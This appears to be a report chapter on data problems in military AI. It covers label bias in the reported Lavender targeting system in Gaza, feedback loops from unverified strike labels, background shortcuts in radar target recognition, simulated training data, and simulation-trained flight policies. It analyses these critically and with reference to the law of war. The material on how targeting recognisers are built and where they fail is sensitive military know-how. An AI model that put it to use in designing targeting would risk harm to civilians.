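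An engineer could roughly gauge the divergence term in the bound on field error by running the naming test on training images and unlabelled images from a new theatre. If a good classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, the inputs are probably similar, though concept shift is still possible because the test doesn't use the vehicle labels. If the classifier can tell them apart, the engineer still has to find out why. A new landscape would be worrying, but a different video compression setting may be harmless unless the training images of tanks and trucks also came from different cameras and the recogniser learned to tell the cameras apart.

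### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

Label bias is most serious in systems that score people, because membership in an armed group can't be verified with a physical identifier such as a serial number. The best-known case is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

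According to these officers, Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and searched for people with similar characteristics. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He argued that this made the system more likely to select civilians, because it learned to treat their communication patterns as signs of militancy. Such errors can also affect many people who were never mislabelled. If rescue workers make many short calls after an air strike and are labelled as operatives in the training data, a model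 may also give high ratings to doctors and ambulance drivers who do the same.

The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it right in 90% of cases, after which the army approved its wide use. Since the sample contained only people whom Lavender had selected, the 90% is its precision and does not show how many militants it missed. If that precision held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. Precision may have been lower in practice, because one officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and lowering a threshold usually reduces precision.

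It also matters what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing, which implies a different standard. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the government payroll as a correct answer. The check then could not have detected the label bias, however many people it covered.

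Phones changing hands were another reported source of error, besides loose labels. The officer who described the changing thresholds said that most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a relative or someone else. The model may have scored the phone's record correctly, but the army linked it to the wrong man. Distribution shift could have added errors too. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists changing phones every few months among the features that could raise a person's rating in a system of this kind. Another source told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If a model learned from peacetime records that frequent changes were suspicious, this sign would become much less useful once the war began.

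The Israeli military (IDF) denies using any AI system that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In a statement to the Guardian, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

A 2023 lecture is hard to reconcile with the first part of this denial. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the army had such a model, but does not show how the army used one after October 2023 or whether the labels were loose. The claim about the training data comes from one anonymous source. A second officer partly supports it, saying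 that civil defence workers and police appeared among the targets when the army defined "operative" more broadly. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that a machine-learned targeting model would probably reproduce the biases of the people who built and trained it. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli army had a process for correcting its model while it was in use.

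### When past strikes become labels

Updating a model during a war can make it worse if the new labels come from its own output. The following example is invented and does not describe Lavender.

Suppose a model scores each man by the share of men on file with the same pattern of phone use who are recorded as operatives. Analysts have investigated 100 men with one such pattern and found that 20 were operatives, so the pattern scores 20%. The army normally strikes only men who score above 50%. One week it runs short of targets, lowers the threshold to 20% and strikes 100 more men with this pattern. On average, 20 of them are operatives and 80 are civilians. Nobody investigates afterwards, and the staff record all 100 as operatives.

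| Stage | Men on file | Recorded as operatives | Score | True share of fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the investigation | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| After 100 strikes | 200 | 120 | 60% | 20% |
| After 200 strikes | 300 | 220 | 73% | 20% |

After the first 100 strikes, the pattern scores 60%, which is above the normal threshold. The army can now strike men with this pattern routinely, and each strike raises the score further. If someone checks the strikes against the file, the precision appears to be 100% instead of the true 20%, because every man the army struck is on record as an operative.

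The error comes from recording people as operatives without investigating them. If analysts had investigated the first 100 men after the strikes and recorded 20 fighters, the file would list 40 fighters among 200 men and the score would have stayed at 20%. If a pattern's score is too low, the army never strikes men who show that pattern, so the file gains no new labels for them and the score stays too low.

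### Data problems in conflict and the law of war

The data a system collects in the field can be faulty too. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. The last condition amounts to having no distribution shift. The first three can fail even when the training data are excellent, for example if dust hides half a vehicle or a sensor reports the wrong position.

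Holland Michel argues that such data is hard to get because war environments are harsh, complex, fast-changing and adversarial. Armies therefore cannot always expect autonomous systems to perform as well in use as in testing. He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", since armies can know that failures will happen but not what they will be. In UNIDIR's (2021) press release, he describes the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for many cases of dataset bias. An army whose training images show no snow can expect trouble in winter, even if it can't predict which vehicle the system will misidentify.

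Whether an army could have known about a bias matters legally. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers both autonomous weapons and systems that support human targeting decisions. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, observe that governments often mention bias but seldom discuss in depth how it causes harm. They argue that it takes subtler forms than the policy debate suggests, and that it may affect compliance with three rules of the law of war:

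- Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. A model trained on loose labels can blur that line for thousands of people at once.
- Proportionality forbids attacks that are likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. If a system's training data contained few civilians indoors or at night, it may undercount the people in a building.
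- Precautions in attack require commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians.

Bruun and Bo consider precautions especially important. They suit dataset bias because an army can examine its training data long before an attack and add checks where the data are weak. Those checks have to address the particular bias. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check cannot catch a male rescue worker wrongly marked as an operative. The independent examination that the IDF says it requires could catch the error if the analyst uses a stricter definition of "operative" than the one used to label the training data.

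## Shortcuts: right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled data by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that data but is not part of what makes the label correct. If every tank in a dataset stands on grass and every truck on asphalt, a recogniser that only detects grass will pass any test drawn from the same dataset but fail to recognise a tank on a road.

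*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects such failures from many areas of machine learning. One model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differed between hospitals.

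### Why training rewards shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all distinguished the training pictures equally well. People would go by shape, but the training pictures contained nothing to make that rule better than the other two.

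The training penalty, $-\ln p_k$, depends only on the model's confidence in the correct label, so any feature that separates the classes will lower it. Once a shortcut works, there is also little pressure to learn anything else. The pull on the correct class's score $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_k)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1$$

When the model gives an image a $p_k$ of 0.10, the image pulls the score up with a strength of 0.90. At a $p_k$ of 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. If grass alone makes the model confident, pictures of tanks on grass will hardly change the weights, and the model may learn little about turrets and tracks. Geirhos and colleagues note that this penalty encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

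Whether a predictor is simple depends on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons so easily. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) also describes how networks tend to learn easy features rather than those that make up the object. It adds that shortcuts are hard to remove when the training images share a bias such as similar backgrounds.

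A shortcut can even be the best possible rule for the training distribution. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of tanks and trucks, with 95% of the tanks on grass and 95% of the trucks on asphalt. Suppose also that a vehicle's outline indicates the right class 90% of the time, whatever the vehicle stands on. When a vehicle on grass has the outline of a truck, the grass favours "tank" by 19 to 1 and the outline favours "truck" by 9 to 1, so the better answer is "tank". The most accurate rule is therefore to classify by the ground alone, which scores 95% on the test set. Where both vehicles are equally likely to be on grass, that rule scores 50%, while classifying by outline would still score 90%.

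D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because the model that is most accurate on the training data has to use the misleading feature. Their example is a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn round the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the label in the training data, but in normal use the model would see lesions before any doctor had marked them.

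### Equal scores, different rules

Suppose the outline is also right 95% of the time. Following the outline and following the ground both score 95%, and so does any way of choosing between them when they disagree. The developer can't use test scores to choose between these models, but in the new place a model that follows the outline would score 95% and one that follows the ground would score 50%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same test score. Which one the developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights.

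In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have picked the most robust one.

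The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The copies scored 25.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Any two of them still gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same classes. Some of that disagreement is expected, because two models that are usually wrong can choose different wrong answers.

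A medical imaging experiment by D'Amour and colleagues resembles a change of sensor in a targeting system. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical patterns of confidence on each familiar camera but clearly different ones on the new camera. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain the increase in variation.

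An army that retrains a recogniser and gets the same test score can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one in the field. Both might get worse because of distribution shift, and underspecification means they might get worse by different amounts or on different vehicles.

### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Researchers have known about a shortcut in MSTAR for more than 20 years. *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared results on MSTAR with those on a British dataset collected by QinetiQ. According to Shaya, that paper and another by Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against assuming that MSTAR scores would hold in real conditions.

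In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017), Belloni, Balleri and colleagues also noted that some methods classified MSTAR images well with the targets hidden. In their survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the correlation between targets and backgrounds among the dataset's major flaws.

Shaya tested whether the shortcut persists with a modern network and with the newer ATRNet-STAR, whose makers had criticised MSTAR for its single grass field. Shaya centred a square on each vehicle and zeroed the pixels either inside it, leaving only the background, or outside it, leaving the vehicle and the ground close to it. Shaya then trained and tested a separate network on each kind of image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. "New scenes" refers to the scene test, in which the network trains only on sandstone and bare soil.

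| What the network receives | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | Held-out images, training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Position of the square only | not needed | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR comes from images in which a square of 96 by 96 pixels is blank, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. With a blank square 64 pixels across, accuracy was 74.9%. Since the larger square made so little difference, the information must be spread through the clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame, so the effect doesn't depend on a large pretrained model.

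A mask can itself create a shortcut. If its size varied with the vehicle, for example, a network could learn to recognise trucks by their large blank squares. Shaya used the same mask size for every image in a test, and adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels so that a bright vehicle could not affect the shade of the ground around it. The square is always in the middle on MSTAR, but vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, and some types might tend to appear in particular parts of the image. Shaya therefore trained a network only on maps of which pixels were hidden. It scored 5.2%, so the mask's position reveals a little about the vehicle type, but far too little to explain 63.3%.

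Shadows may also leak information about the target. A truck three metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long when the radar looks down at 15°. If a pixel of ATRNet-STAR covers about as much ground as the radar's resolution, 12 to 15 centimetres, the blank 80-pixel square is only 10 to 12 metres across, and the end of the shadow would extend beyond it. Shadows probably explain little of the score, though. A truck would still cast a shadow in a new scene, yet background-only accuracy there was 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% for position alone.

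Near-copies of training images in the test set may explain more of the 63.3%. Because the standard test splits images at random, many test images may show a patch of ground that also appears in the training images, from the same angle but in another polarisation. Recognising that patch is still a shortcut, but the figure would then be partly due to a flaw in how the test was split.

Because each network was trained on masked images, the background-only scores show how much a network can learn from the background, not how much the full-image network uses it. To test the latter, Belloni's group later took a classifier trained on full MSTAR images and hid parts of the test images, according to Shaya. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden and to 33% with the clutter hidden. The blank areas themselves may have caused part of each drop, since the classifier had seen none in training.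 Geng and others avoided blanks by giving the test vehicles different clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60%.

### A change of scene

The table's new-scenes column gives the clearest evidence that the background hurts accuracy. Accuracy on full images fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. When Shaya removed the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. It rose in all three scenes, from 23.9% to 32.5% in the factory, from 22.2% to 30.2% in the city and from 20.0% to 23.9% in the woodland. If the full-image network had been ignoring the background, removing it should have made no difference.

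The background-only network named the correct vehicle type in 75.6% of held-out images from the two scenes. Knowing only which scene an image came from would allow about 4%, because all 40 types appear on the sandstone and 11 of them also appear on the bare soil. The network must therefore have used finer details of the background, perhaps of the spot where each vehicle was parked, and such details are useless in a new city.

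This failure was mostly the same in every copy of the network. The three seeds averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, up from 0.1 points in the training scenes. D'Amour and colleagues would expect this larger spread, but it is tiny next to the 74-point drop, so training more copies and choosing the best would not have helped much.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which might have been expected to rely less on shortcuts because it had first learned from about 180,000 radar images, whereas the main network had first learned from ordinary photographs. Its developers hid parts of each radar image and trained the model to fill them in, which requires no labels. Shaya then trained it further on the labelled vehicles. On full images it matched the main network, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, which were 5.9 and 4.2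 points higher than the main network's scores.

This shows only that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else, though Shaya takes it to mean that SARATR-X relies on the background more. One possible reason for the result is that filling in missing parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about terrain, but Shaya did not test this.

In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% with only the vehicle visible, so it too did better without the background. It scored lower than the main network in both cases, but in the dataset's official results for full images it scored higher, with 19.5% against 16.5% for a network of the same type as the main one. Their ranking evidently depends on how they are trained. In both sets of results, pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem.

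These findings come from a single-author preprint that tested two large networks, each trained in one way, with three seeds. ATRNet-STAR has only civilian vehicles, so the results for changes of scene may not carry over exactly to tanks. However, the differences are large compared with the spread between seeds, and the code is public. Earlier work also supports the MSTAR result well, but the ATRNet-STAR results still need independent replication.

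### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous example of a shortcut in a military system probably never happened. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote that the army had trained an early neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network worked on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set taken in the same woods. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

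The article called this a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he retold the story in a book the same year. Gwern Branwen collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on nearly everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman thought a well-known set of test images might be the origin, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

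Two parts of the story can be traced. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk about such a network half a century earlier. He recalled suggesting there that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

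Branwen theorizes that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's project and that people later repeated his question as if it were a finding. This is plausible, but Fredkin did not name the speaker, and he was recalling the event 50 years later. If it was Kanal's project, Fredkin was probably wrong, because the team's early studies describe a processing step that removes the overall brightness of an image. It is hard to be certain, because a failure described in a classified report would leave no public trace.

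*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that a modern network is unlikely to make this mistake. Developers usually standardise brightness, shift and flip the training images, and start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from many photographs. They can also produce heatmaps that show which parts of an image affect the answer. Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but doubts that it is particularly serious or common in practice.

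Shaya's experiments support part of this argument. None of the networks relied on brightness alone, and 22.8% accuracy in new scenes is still nine times better than guessing. Heatmaps can also work. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing used them to show that a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. But Shaya's main network had the other safeguards on Branwen's list: it was first trained on photographs, its images had standardised contrast, and the training images were flipped and shifted. It still learned the background, and it misidentified more than three in four vehicles in new scenes.

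The radar experiments are therefore much better evidence than the tank story. Anyone can download the images, repeat the masking and look for a mistake in the method. Versions of the tank story disagree about whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine.

### Remedies, and why removing the background is not enough

Removing the background before training is the simplest remedy, but it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost in the new scenes. The network that received only the vehicle still fell 64 points, from 94.7% to 30.8%.

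Part of the reason is that the "vehicle only" images still contain a lot of ground. The visible square has 6,400 pixels, while the box that labellers drew round a typical vehicle has about 2,000, so roughly two thirds of what the network received was ground, shadow or neighbouring objects. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf make the same criticism of studies that crop MSTAR images to reduce the effect of the background.

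The scene also changes the radar image of the vehicle itself. Pulses can bounce off a nearby wall before they reach the vehicle, trees can block part of the beam, and a shadow has a different shape on rough ground. In addition, 29 of the 40 vehicle types appear in only one of the two training scenes, so the network had no examples showing which of their features stay the same when the scene changes. Shaya did not measure how much each of these causes contributes.

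Cropping the image closely around the vehicle would remove more of the ground, but it requires knowing where the vehicle is. Shaya took the location from the labellers' boxes. In the field, another model would have to find the vehicle first, and it might also do worse in a new scene, so the 30.8% is probably optimistic for a complete system.

Developers can also break the link between vehicle and background. The most direct way is to photograph every type of vehicle in every scene, so that the ground no longer predicts the type. Where that is too expensive, they can paste vehicles onto other backgrounds, as Geng and others did with MSTAR. Pasting is imperfect for radar because it doesn't reproduce how a vehicle's echoes interact with its surroundings. Other researchers have changed the training penalty to keep a model's answer the same when the clutter changes. Shaya points out that all these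 methods have been tested on MSTAR, and leaves it to future work to find out which still work after a real change of scene.

Blocking one shortcut may also lead a model to another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed it, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Similarly, if developers delete ethnicity from the data used by a system that scores people, the system may still infer it from a person's home district or the people they call.

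Since no method reliably prevents shortcuts, developers need tests that detect them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ from the training data in a known way but still have a clear right answer. D'Amour and colleagues add that developers should train several copies of a model and compare them on such tests. For radar, Shaya proposes that every paper report background-only and vehicle-only accuracy alongside the usual score. This takes two extra training runs.

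A high score on the background alone indicates that a shortcut is available, but a low score does not prove that the model has learned the right rule, because a shortcut can also be a feature of the vehicle itself, such as a dent on MSTAR's only T-62.

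## Training on simulated data

The surest way to stop a recogniser from relying on the ground around a vehicle is to image every type of vehicle on every kind of ground, but no army can do that with real vehicles. A vehicle's radar image also depends on the radar, the direction and steepness of the beam, where the turret points and whether the crew has fitted extra fuel tanks. Imaging ten vehicles from 720 directions at three depression angles takes 21,600 images. Adding eight turret positions, fuel tanks on or off and nine kinds of ground raises the total to over three million. An army may also have no radar images of an enemy's newest tank. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, call it infeasible to collect enough real measurements and see simulation as the only viable alternative.

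Developers also train recognisers on computer-generated images, which introduces another distribution shift. The synthetic-to-measured gap is the accuracy lost when a recogniser trained on simulated sensor data is used on real data. Its size depends on whether the score on real images is subtracted from the same recogniser's score on simulated images or from the score of a recogniser trained on real images, and the two results can differ a lot.

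### From a 3D model to a radar image

Camus and colleagues used two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, both from Scalian DS, the French company where most of the team works. The company has developed MOCEM for the French defence ministry for more than 20 years, while Salsa is new. The team simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles in roughly five steps, each of which simplifies something.

1. The team took one ready-made 3D model per vehicle type from the internet. Such models contain mistakes. In an earlier study, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, compared theirs with what they knew of the real vehicles. The bulldozer was 30 cm too long and had its blade in the air instead of on the ground, and the truck lacked a rear bumper and a winch.
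2. They gave each surface a generic material with a fixed reflectivity. In the earlier study, a log tied to the back of the anti-aircraft gun was mistakenly metal.
3. The simulator calculates the echoes. Solving the full equations for radio waves would take too long, so both programs treat the waves as rays that bounce like light off a mirror, and calculate the reflected field in more detail only at the last surface. MOCEM searches for simple shapes that give strong echoes, such as plates and right-angled corners, and counts at most three bounces. Salsa fires a dense grid of rays and follows each for up to five bounces, whatever shapes it hits. As the team used them, neither program modelled diffraction, the bending of waves round edges.
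4. The simulator forms the image. A real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses from along its path. The simulators calculate the echoes once, from the middle of the path, so they miss effects such as the gradual change of shadows as the aircraft moves.
5. A program blurs the result to the radar's resolution and adds ground clutter and thermal noise. The team copied the characteristics of MSTAR's radar, which is fair, since an army usually knows its own sensor.

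The labels are exact because the program generates each image from a specified vehicle model. The simulated clutter is also unrelated to vehicle type, which removes the background cue found in MSTAR.

Camus and colleagues say that people would have difficulty telling the simulated images from the real ones by eye. A network may still detect differences. In the UNIDIR primer *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Deng (2023) calls these subtle differences the "reality gap" and warns that sophisticated models often learn to exploit them.

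In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the number of rays traced by the radar simulator Salsa. With one ray per square centimetre, Salsa made 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card, and recognisers trained on them scored 85% on real MSTAR images. Tracing a hundred times as many rays took about seven hours and did not improve accuracy. The remaining errors probably come from the 3D models or from physics that the simulator leaves out, rather than from too few rays.

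### Scores on real radar images

The highest scores come from SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), a public dataset that pairs each real radar image with a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle. In 2021, Inkawhich and others trained recognisers only on the simulated images and scored almost 95% on the real ones. Camus and colleagues report that this took several techniques on top of ordinary training. A plain network scored 64%, even though the simulated images were about as close to the real ones as anyone could make them.

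SAMPLE's simulated images come from 3D models of the actual vehicles in the MSTAR collection, with details based on notes and photographs from the site. Each real image was also shifted until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing the vehicle that the recogniser is meant to identify. The images cover only azimuths from 10° to 80°, so there are no views from straight ahead, side-on or behind.

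In 2022, Camus and colleagues removed two of these advantages by testing on the original, unshifted images and adding other individual T-72 tanks and BMP-2 troop carriers, which differed from the 3D models. The best of the ten methods they tried scored 66%, about 23 percentage points below the same method's 89.5% on the original test. (The "almost 95%" came from averaging several networks.) Randomly shifting the training images makes a network less sensitive to the vehicle's position, and without these shifts the method scored only 47%. The test was still easy, because three quarters of the simulated images matched the real vehicles.

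In the next, harder test, Camus and colleagues trained on images they had simulated from ready-made 3D models, with no alignment, and tested on MSTAR's real images taken from all around the vehicles. The table shows how accuracy has improved.

| Simulated training images | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM, best method from the SAMPLE work plus random shifts (2022) | 54.5% |
| MOCEM, Camus and colleagues' own method (2022) | 75.3% |
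| MOCEM, improved method (2025) | 80.6% |
| Salsa (2025) | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together (2025) | 87.9% |
| Salsa with nine ground surfaces (2026) | 87% |

The two simulators used the same 3D models and materials, and the recognisers were trained in the same way, so the 5.8-point difference between the simulators in 2025 comes from how they calculate echoes, including the effect of the ground. A developer who had only MOCEM might have blamed the 3D models for errors that a different simulator would have avoided.

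Camus and colleagues combined the simulators so that the errors of one might offset those of the other. This added 1.6 points, or about 50 of the 3,203 test images. They call this significant because only 14 points remained to be gained, but that is not a statistical test. Training on both simulators also provides more images, which could explain part of the gain.

About a third of the remaining errors are confusions between the T-72 and the T-62, which are about the same size. The combined recogniser mistook 20.4% of T-72 images for the T-62. Counting the two as one class raises accuracy to 92.1%, which may be the more useful number for an army that only needs to tell tanks from other vehicles.

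Shaya's network, trained on real images, scored 99.1% on MSTAR, about 11 points more than the best result from training on simulated images. But it was tested on the same individual vehicles it had trained on. In 2022, Camus and colleagues tried a fairer comparison by training a recogniser on real images that included only one individual T-72. It identified 93.4% of the images of that tank and 71.6% of the images of the other two T-72s. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80.5% and 67.7%. Their recogniser trained on simulated images scored 77.2% on the T-72 and 80.2% on the BMP-2, higher than the recogniser trained on real images scored on vehicles that were not in its training set.

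The result is encouraging for simulation, but it covers only two classes. The recogniser trained on simulated images also used a newer network and averaged ten copies, so its lead may come more from the method than from the data.

Camus and colleagues also repeated the 2025 work on a different real dataset, with other vehicles and another radar. The team that made the simulated images and trained the recognisers had never seen the test images. Camus and colleagues describe the results as similar but give no score.

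### Domain randomisation

Much of the improvement over the earlier methods comes from domain randomisation, a technique from robotics. Instead of choosing one value for an uncertain setting, such as the strength of the ground clutter, the developers let a program draw a new value for every image on each pass through the training set. Camus and colleagues vary the resolution, the clutter, the thermal noise and the vehicle's position. If $\theta$ stands for all the settings and $r(\theta)$ for the distribution the program draws them from, the training distribution becomes a mixture:

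$$p(x,y) = \int p_{\text{sim}}(x,y\mid\theta)\,r(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Developers hope that the real world will look like one more variation. This works only if the real settings lie within the range that $r$ covers and the simulator produces realistic images at those settings. Wider ranges help with the first requirement but not the second. For example, varying the clutter does not add diffraction to a simulator that omits it.

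Randomising the simulation settings helps most when developers know little about the true values. In 2022, Camus and colleagues tested a simpler version of their recogniser on MSTAR. It scored 25.5% when trained with clutter fixed at a badly chosen level, 43.1% with clutter fixed near its true level, and 50.5% with randomised settings.

The 2026 study applied the same idea to the radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground. When Camus and colleagues left these reflections out, accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9%, and with perfectly flat ground it was 79.4%. With rough ground it ranged from 82.3% to 86.4%, depending on which of nine surfaces they used. Recognisers trained on a mixture of all nine averaged 86.5%, and combining five of them gave 87%. Training on the mixture was therefore about as accurate as training on the best single surface, and developers didn't need to know which surface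 that was.

MSTAR covers too few kinds of ground to test whether a recogniser trained on simulated data copes with other surfaces, so Camus and colleagues tested this on simulated images. Recognisers trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when the surface changed, while those trained on a mixture of surfaces averaged 93.6% across all nine. The latter scored 87% on real images, even though the researchers had altered the simulated test images to make them harder. A developer who tested only on simulated images would therefore have overestimated the recognisers' accuracy on real ones.

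None of the nine surfaces included a wall, a tree or snow. The researchers plan to add trees and bushes, turn the turrets and attach or remove fuel tanks. Each addition covers more real situations but also gives developers another range they can get wrong. If six settings are uncertain, and the range chosen for each independently has a 90% chance of including the true value, the chance that all six ranges do is only 53%.

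### Moving a simulated pilot to a real aircraft

Simulators can also train a control policy, a model that takes in the current situation and outputs an action, such as a movement of the control stick. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions in the simulator, receives points or penalties for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, which builds such policies, describes agents that fly millions of simulated dogfights a day.

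Errors can build up in a policy because each action affects the next input, whereas a recogniser that mislabels one image doesn't change the next. If a policy turns too sharply because the real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one, the aircraft ends up in a position that may have been rare in training, and the next action may be worse.

The best-known public tests of transfer from simulation to flight used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it, with a safety pilot on board to take over. It first flew with policies trained in simulation in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were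 to be expected.

Shield AI, for example, says that pilots in early flights found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. The pilots suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The tests ended with dogfights against a crewed F-16 at distances as close as 2,000 feet, during which the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off. The Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop who won, so the flights are better evidence that the policies could fly safely after repeated corrections than that they could win.

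The policies also had an easier task than a pilot in combat. Air Force test pilot Gregory Search points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the software received the opponent's state directly, possibly as fewer than 100 numbers, and did not have to work it out from sensor data. He also notes that the aircraft had not faced a contested environment or an uncooperative opponent.

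The first of these criticisms is now partly out of date. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which an agent used infrared sensor data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force text carried by EIN Presswire, dates the tests to April 2026 and confirms that the agents used live infrared data. But the count of 27 intercepts does not give a success rate, and neither account describes the T-38 trying to escape.

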